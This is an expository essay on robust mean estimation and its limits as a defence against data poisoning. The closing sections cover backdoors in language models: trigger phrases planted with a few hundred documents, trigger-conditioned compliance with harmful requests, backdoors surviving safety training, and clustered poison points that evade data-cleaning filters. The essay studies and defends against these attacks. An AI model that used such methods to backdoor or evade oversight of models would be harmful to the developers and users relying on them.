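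The ℓ₁ norm on m coordinates is within a constant factor of the ℓ_p norm with p = 1 + 1/log m, so the method loses only logarithmic factors in the ℓ₁ norm. For the earlier problem of learning a discrete distribution from bundles of k draws, the efficient method has error √(ε/k), while an exhaustive search can reach ε/√k, both up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, the efficient method's error is about ten times larger.

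### Why eigenvalues stop at √ε

If Alice places a fraction ε of the data at distance D from the mean in some direction, she moves the mean by about εD and adds about εD² to the variance in that direction. Shifting the mean by Δ therefore adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. At ε = 0.01, a shift of 0.1 adds about 1, while a shift of 0.02 adds only about 0.04.

Suppose Bob knows only that the clean variance is at most 1. It might be close to 0 along Alice's direction, and then she can add almost 1 to the variance without making the data look unusual. Any check based on variance alone can therefore miss a shift of order √ε in the mean. If Bob knows that the clean variance is 1 in every direction, he can detect a much smaller shift.

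The stability condition makes this precise. With the data scaled so that the reference variance is 1, a set is (ε, δ)-stable around μ if every subset holding at least a 1−ε share of the points has

- a mean within δ of μ, and
- a variance around μ between 1−δ²/ε and 1+δ²/ε in every direction.

The first requirement is (δ, ε)-resilience, and stability adds the second. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia wrote in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2021) that every known algorithm for robust mean estimation used stability or a variant of it. Given a stable set, these algorithms estimate the mean in polynomial time with an error of order δ, even if an adversary replaces some of the points.

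The smallest possible δ depends on what Bob knows about the covariance. If he has only an upper bound, δ is of order √ε, and the second requirement is so loose that it does little more than bound the variance. For Gaussian data with identity covariance, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues proved an intermediate result for distributions with bounded kth moments (k ≥ 4) and the same variance in every direction. In this case, an efficient algorithm achieves an error of order ε^(1−1/k), which is the best possible, plus a sampling error of about √(d log d/n).

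The remaining case is distributions with bounded higher moments but an unknown covariance. With four bounded moments and ε = 0.0001, an error of order 0.001 is possible, whereas √ε is 0.01.

### Evidence of hardness

*How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) connected this gap to a problem about graphs. The expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that a random step from a random vertex in the set leaves it. In some graphs, every set containing a fraction δ of the vertices has expansion close to 1, while other graphs contain a set of that size with expansion close to 0. In their small-set expansion hypothesis, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer conjectured that telling these two kinds of graph apart is NP-hard when δ is small enough.

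Hopkins and Li turn each vertex into a point whose coordinates come from the graph's leading eigenvectors. If a small set of vertices traps the random walk, their points lie together on one side, and deleting them moves the mean by at least 0.4√δ. If every small set expands, no deletion of that size moves the mean by more than a small fraction of √δ. The average squared projection is 1 in every direction for both kinds of graph, so an eigenvalue check cannot distinguish them. An efficient test for resilience well below √δ would therefore refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, unless P = NP.

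They proved a similar result for moments. Under the hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can distinguish data whose first 100 moments, say, grow no faster than a Gaussian's from data with a very large fourth moment.

These results concern checking a property of the data, and Bob might be able to estimate the mean without checking it. The case against efficient estimation is weaker, because Hopkins and Li had to make a stronger assumption. They assumed that the graph problem stays hard even when at most one small set traps the walk and every small set disjoint from it expands. Under this assumption, which they call nonstandard, no efficient estimator can exploit resilience to get an error substantially below √ε. They could not extend the argument to bounded moments.

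### Certificates for subgaussian data

Bob can still use higher moments if a bound on them comes with a proof that a computer can find. The kth moments are at most B^k, for an even k, if the polynomial

B^k ‖v‖^k − average of ⟨x−μ, v⟩^k

is never negative. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials. Such a sum-of-squares certificate can be found by semidefinite programming. For example, let x have two independent coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of ⟨x, v⟩⁴ is v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴, and subtracting it from 3‖v‖⁴ leaves 2v₁⁴ + 2v₂⁴, which is a sum of squares.

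For k = 2 a certificate always exists, and the eigenvalue check finds it. From k = 4 on, a polynomial can be nonnegative everywhere without being a sum of squares, so a true moment bound may have no certificate. When certificates exist, algorithms from 2017 and 2018 reach an error of order ε^(1−1/k) in polynomial time for any fixed k. Researchers knew of certificates for distributions with independent coordinates, rotationally symmetric distributions and a few other families. Pravesh Kothari and Steinhardt asked in 2017 whether every subgaussian distribution has them, and many specialists guessed that some do not.

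Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, proved that every subgaussian distribution has a certificate for every even k, with B at most a constant times √k, as for a Gaussian. The proof shows that the certificates exist without constructing them. If a certificate didn't exist, some pseudoexpectation would violate the moment bound. A pseudoexpectation is a rule that assigns numbers to polynomials in v as an average would, and never gives a square a negative value. Diakonikolas and colleagues rewrite the worst possible violation as a maximum of linear functions of the data. Michel Talagrand proved that such a maximum is, on average, at most a constant times as large for subgaussian data as for Gaussian data. Since Gaussians have certificates, the violation cannot occur.

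For general subgaussian data, the best error that efficient algorithms achieve thus fell from √ε to order ε^(1−1/k), for any fixed k. When most of the data is bad, it fell from order 1/√α to an arbitrarily small fixed power of 1/α.

This does not contradict Hopkins and Li, because their hard examples satisfy moment bounds only up to a fixed order, whereas a subgaussian distribution satisfies them at every order. The number of moments that matter grows with the dimension d, and bounds up to an order slightly above d are enough for the 2024 theorem. When d is 10,000, bounding only the first 100 moments is therefore a much weaker assumption than the theorem's.

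The improvement requires more data as well as more time. There is evidence that any efficient algorithm with error ε^(1−1/k) needs a number of samples that grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k. With unlimited time, the number only has to grow in proportion to d. The evidence consists of lower bounds for three broad families of algorithms: those that use only approximate averages over the data, those that evaluate low-degree polynomials of the data, and sum-of-squares methods. These bounds do not rule out an efficient algorithm of another kind.

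### Resilience of the covariance

This difficulty arises even with Gaussian data if Bob doesn't know the covariance, because Alice can hide a shift in a direction where the true variance is small. Bob could estimate the covariance first, but to do that he needs to know that no small group of clean points contributes much of the covariance.

Two months after the subgaussian theorem, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, gave efficient certificates of this kind. For n Gaussian points in d dimensions, they bound the largest value of

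(1/n) Σ_{i∈T} ⟨x_i, v⟩²

over all unit vectors v and all sets T of εn points. When ε is small and n is much larger than d, this value is small, but proving it for a given dataset is another matter. The fourth-moment method needed more than about εd² points, and another method worked only for ε below 1/√d. The new certificates need about ε²d², times an arbitrarily small power of d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is a reduction from 5 million points to 250,000, ignoring the extra factors.

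Diakonikolas and colleagues can estimate the covariance of contaminated Gaussian data to within 10% in every direction, using about the same number of samples plus a term close to d. They can also push the error in the mean below √ε with fewer than d² samples, provided ε shrinks slowly as d grows. For a constant ε, an earlier lower bound for algorithms that use only approximate averages suggests that about d² samples are needed. Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials suggest that no efficient method can estimate the covariance this well with far fewer than ε²d² samples, so the new covariance estimate is close to the limit.

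## What resilience says about data poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack that adds or alters training data to change what a model learns. Alice's game is a simple form of it, so Proposition 2 gives Bob a guarantee against poisoning under three conditions:

- Alice supplies at most a share ε of the data, with ε below one half.
- The clean data are resilient in the representation Bob uses, such as word counts, pixel values or the internal features of a neural network.
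- The harm Bob cares about is an error in a mean, or in another parameter that he can estimate robustly.

Bob's error is then at most 2σ*(ε/(1−ε)), wherever Alice puts her points. In their 2018 paper, Steinhardt and colleagues proved theorems but reported no experiments with attacks. The experiments came from other work, which mostly used related conditions instead of resilience.

### Cleaning the data

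In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who discards outliers and trains a classifier on the remaining data. They wanted to bound the damage any attack on a given dataset could do.

Suppose Bob discards all points outside a fixed region F, so only points inside F are of any use to Alice. He then chooses parameters θ that minimize the total loss, where the loss is a number, never negative, for how badly the classifier fits an example. If Alice adds ε points for every clean one, Bob's average loss on the clean data is at most

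min over θ of [clean loss at θ + ε × (largest loss at θ of any point in F)].

For linear classifiers with a convex loss, Bob can often compute this bound efficiently. The computation also produces an actual attack, made up of the worst points it finds, that often comes close to the bound. The bound extends to new data if the training set is large and the clean points that Bob discards matter little.

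A simple outlier filter protected two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. But on IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. These certificates don't use resilience. Each covers one dataset and one region F, and if Bob has to estimate F from poisoned data, Alice can shift F too.

A year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented attacks that got past five common data-cleaning methods, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised error from 3% to 24% for a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

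The attacks put many points in almost the same place. A method that looks for points far from their neighbours misses them, because the poisoned points are one another's neighbours. Another method assumes that clean data vary along a few main directions and removes points far from those directions, but a tight cluster can create a new main direction. Koh and colleagues also proved that, against certain linear classifiers, an attacker who puts all the poisoned points at two distinct locations, one per class, can achieve whatever a more scattered attack can, provided the filter accepts points in a fixed, convex region.

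Alice exploited this weakness with her pile at distance 100. All five methods score points one at a time, whereas resilience concerns the combined effect of a group on an average. The attacks are therefore evidence against this kind of cleaning, but they don't contradict the theorem.

### Robust gradients

Bob can use robust mean estimation in training by applying it to the average gradient. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. Training typically ends near parameters where the average gradient is zero, and Alice can change the result only by changing that average. If the task is to estimate a mean, with loss ½‖x−θ‖², the gradient is θ−x, and Bob's problem is again robust mean estimation.

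*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general method. Bob trains the model as usual and computes each example's gradient at the final parameters. He finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie furthest out along it, and trains again. Sever uses the direction of greatest variation to find suspect examples, whereas the cleaning method that Koh and colleagues fooled relied on the main directions of variation to represent clean data.

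The theorem behind Sever assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for all parameters considered. With enough data, the gradient of the true average loss at Sever's answer is of order σ√ε in any dimension, apart from the training procedure's own error. For a neural network, this means only that Bob has nearly reached a stationary point, which may not be a good one. If the true loss curves upwards by at least ξ in every direction, the loss at Sever's answer is within order εσ²/ξ of the minimum.

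Sever assumes bounded variance, which is a stronger condition than resilience. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention resilience only at the end of their paper, as a possible template for finding properties of real datasets that allow robust estimation.

When attacks generated by the method of Koh and colleagues poisoned 1% of the Enron data, Sever's worst error was 7.3%. The other defences had worst errors of 13.4% to 20.5%, and the error without poisoning was 3%. On a drug-design dataset with 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

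With 3% poisoned data, Sever's worst error on Enron rose to 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks caused errors well above 7%, because the first classifier fitted some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero. These emails stood out only after Sever had removed other poisoned emails. A third round of removal brought the error below 7.5% for all six attacks. These results are encouraging, but the Enron attacks were designed to evade other defences, and an attacker who targeted Sever might do better.

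### Backdoors in learned features

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only on inputs containing a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in an image. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images can stand out in the features a trained network computes, even though they may not in the raw data. The trigger is a strong clue to the label Alice wants, so training tends to amplify it. Their defense finds the direction in which these features vary most and removes the images with the largest projections onto it.

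The poisoned images have to be shifted far from the clean ones to outweigh the clean variance σ². A share ε shifted by Δ adds about εΔ² to the variance, which exceeds σ² only when Δ is above about σ/√ε. This threshold is 4.5σ for ε = 0.05 and 32σ for ε = 0.001.

SPECTRE, a 2021 defence by Jonathan Hayase and colleagues, makes smaller shifts easier to detect. It robustly estimates the covariance of the clean features, then rescales all the features so that the clean ones have about the same variance in every direction. A shift can then stand out even if large natural variation in other directions would have hidden it before. Like the stability condition, this method uses the covariance as well as the mean. Neither defence tests for resilience itself.

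Both also need the poisoned features to differ from the clean ones, and an attacker can prevent this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method of Tran, Li and Madry on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 images in each set, but for most pairs of image categories none of these was poisoned. In the best case, it caught about half of the poisoned images. It performed poorly because the poisoned and clean features overlapped. The average of the features can therefore stay almost unchanged while the model acquires a backdoor.

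### When data are scarce

The estimators in these defences need many examples relative to the number of dimensions, and real datasets often have too few. The Enron dataset, for example, has 4,137 training emails, each with 5,116 word counts. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested robust estimators in this situation, using Gaussian data in 500 dimensions with a tenth of the points corrupted.

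| Estimator | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvalue filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Eigenvalue filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy filter, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy filter, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

The eigenvalue filter removes points that lie far out in the direction of greatest variance. The quantum entropy filter considers many directions at once. In their original form, both did far worse than the ordinary average.

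The cause was the filters' stopping threshold. The true variance is 1 in every direction, and the filters delete points until no direction of the sample has a variance above 1.69. But a clean sample with as many dimensions as points has a variance of about 4 in some direction, so the filters kept deleting good points until hardly any were left. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which allows for this larger variance. The errors then nearly matched those from averaging only the clean points, which are about 1.05 and 1.67.

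Anderson and Phillips also tried features from four language models, for 400 sentences containing the word "field". The clean sentences were about farmland and the corrupted ones about fields of study. Here the eigenvalue filter failed badly even with the new threshold. The quantum entropy filter came close to the clean average, but only with a rule that stopped it after it had removed twice the expected share of bad points. They attribute the failures to the filters' reliance on Gaussian data with a known covariance. Bob therefore has to check the condition on the clean data separately for each representation he uses.

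### Poisoned language models

Developers train language models on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much poisoned text it takes to create a backdoor. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not.

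The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, ε was 0.00016%. For the smallest, it was 0.0035%.

Alice's share is therefore far below the limit. A guarantee covering 0.1% of the tokens would cover about 155,000 such documents in the largest dataset. At the share she used, bounded variance limits the shift in a mean to about 0.0013 standard deviations. The attack was about equally strong on the largest and smallest models, though it should have been almost five times weaker on the largest if the harm had followed the √ε rule.

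It is harder to say whether the clean data are resilient. A gradient for the largest model has 13 billion coordinates, while 260 billion tokens make up only about 155 million documents of this length. Bob would have about 84 dimensions per document, compared with at most 2.5 in the table above. The gradients may vary mostly in a few directions, which would help him, but he would have to verify that.

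The third condition is the one that clearly fails, because the harm is not an error in an average. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the model complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

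Later training might still remove backdoors. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived realistic safety training, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this for models that act as agents, using a larger budget of 0.1% of the training tokens. The backdoors survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and at the same budget the attack worked better on larger models.

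### Why a small average error allows a backdoor

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the model fails every time it does, the average failure rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points. If the trigger never appears in clean data, the average failure rate on clean data doesn't change.

A linear classifier shows how training produces this result. Suppose one of its features equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so their gradient for this feature's coefficient is zero, and only Alice's examples change it. A smaller ε makes each update to the coefficient smaller, but clean examples never counteract these updates, so with enough training the coefficient can still become large. Sever's guarantee holds throughout, since the coefficient doesn't affect the true average loss.

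A trigger violates the assumption that Zhu and colleagues needed for linear regression. Language models are not linear, but they have the same problem wherever the clean data don't determine their behaviour.

Bob could choose a different loss. A penalty of ½λw² on each coefficient w would keep the trigger's coefficient below εg/λ, where g is the largest gradient that one of Alice's examples can have along it. If λ is well above ε, this makes the backdoor weak. But it also weakens every equally rare feature of the honest data. If only 250 honest documents mention some person, a model that 250 documents can't influence won't learn anything about that person. In this respect the clean data aren't resilient, because deleting a tiny share of them changes what the model should learn.

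He could also demand good behaviour in every context, not just on average. The relevant fraction is then Alice's share of the documents containing the trigger. If no clean document contains it, her share is 100%, and no estimator can help. Bob would need 2,250 clean documents with the same phrase to reduce her share to 10%, and he doesn't know which phrase she chose. Adding clean examples with random phrases might not help either, since Souly and colleagues found that the backdoored models mostly behaved normally on phrases that resembled the trigger.

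A different representation is more promising if it lets Bob examine small groups of documents. In the full dataset, 250 poisoned documents would have to stand out by almost 800 standard deviations to dominate the variance. In a group of 5,000 documents that included all 250, they would make up 5% and would need to stand out by only about 4.5 standard deviations. Bob still has to find the right group, and the features have to separate the poisoned documents from the clean ones. The hidden-trigger attack prevented that separation for images.

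Because developers cannot guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends monitoring what a deployed agent does. A monitor can block a harmful action without identifying the documents that caused it, but the monitor has to recognize the action as harmful when the trigger appears.
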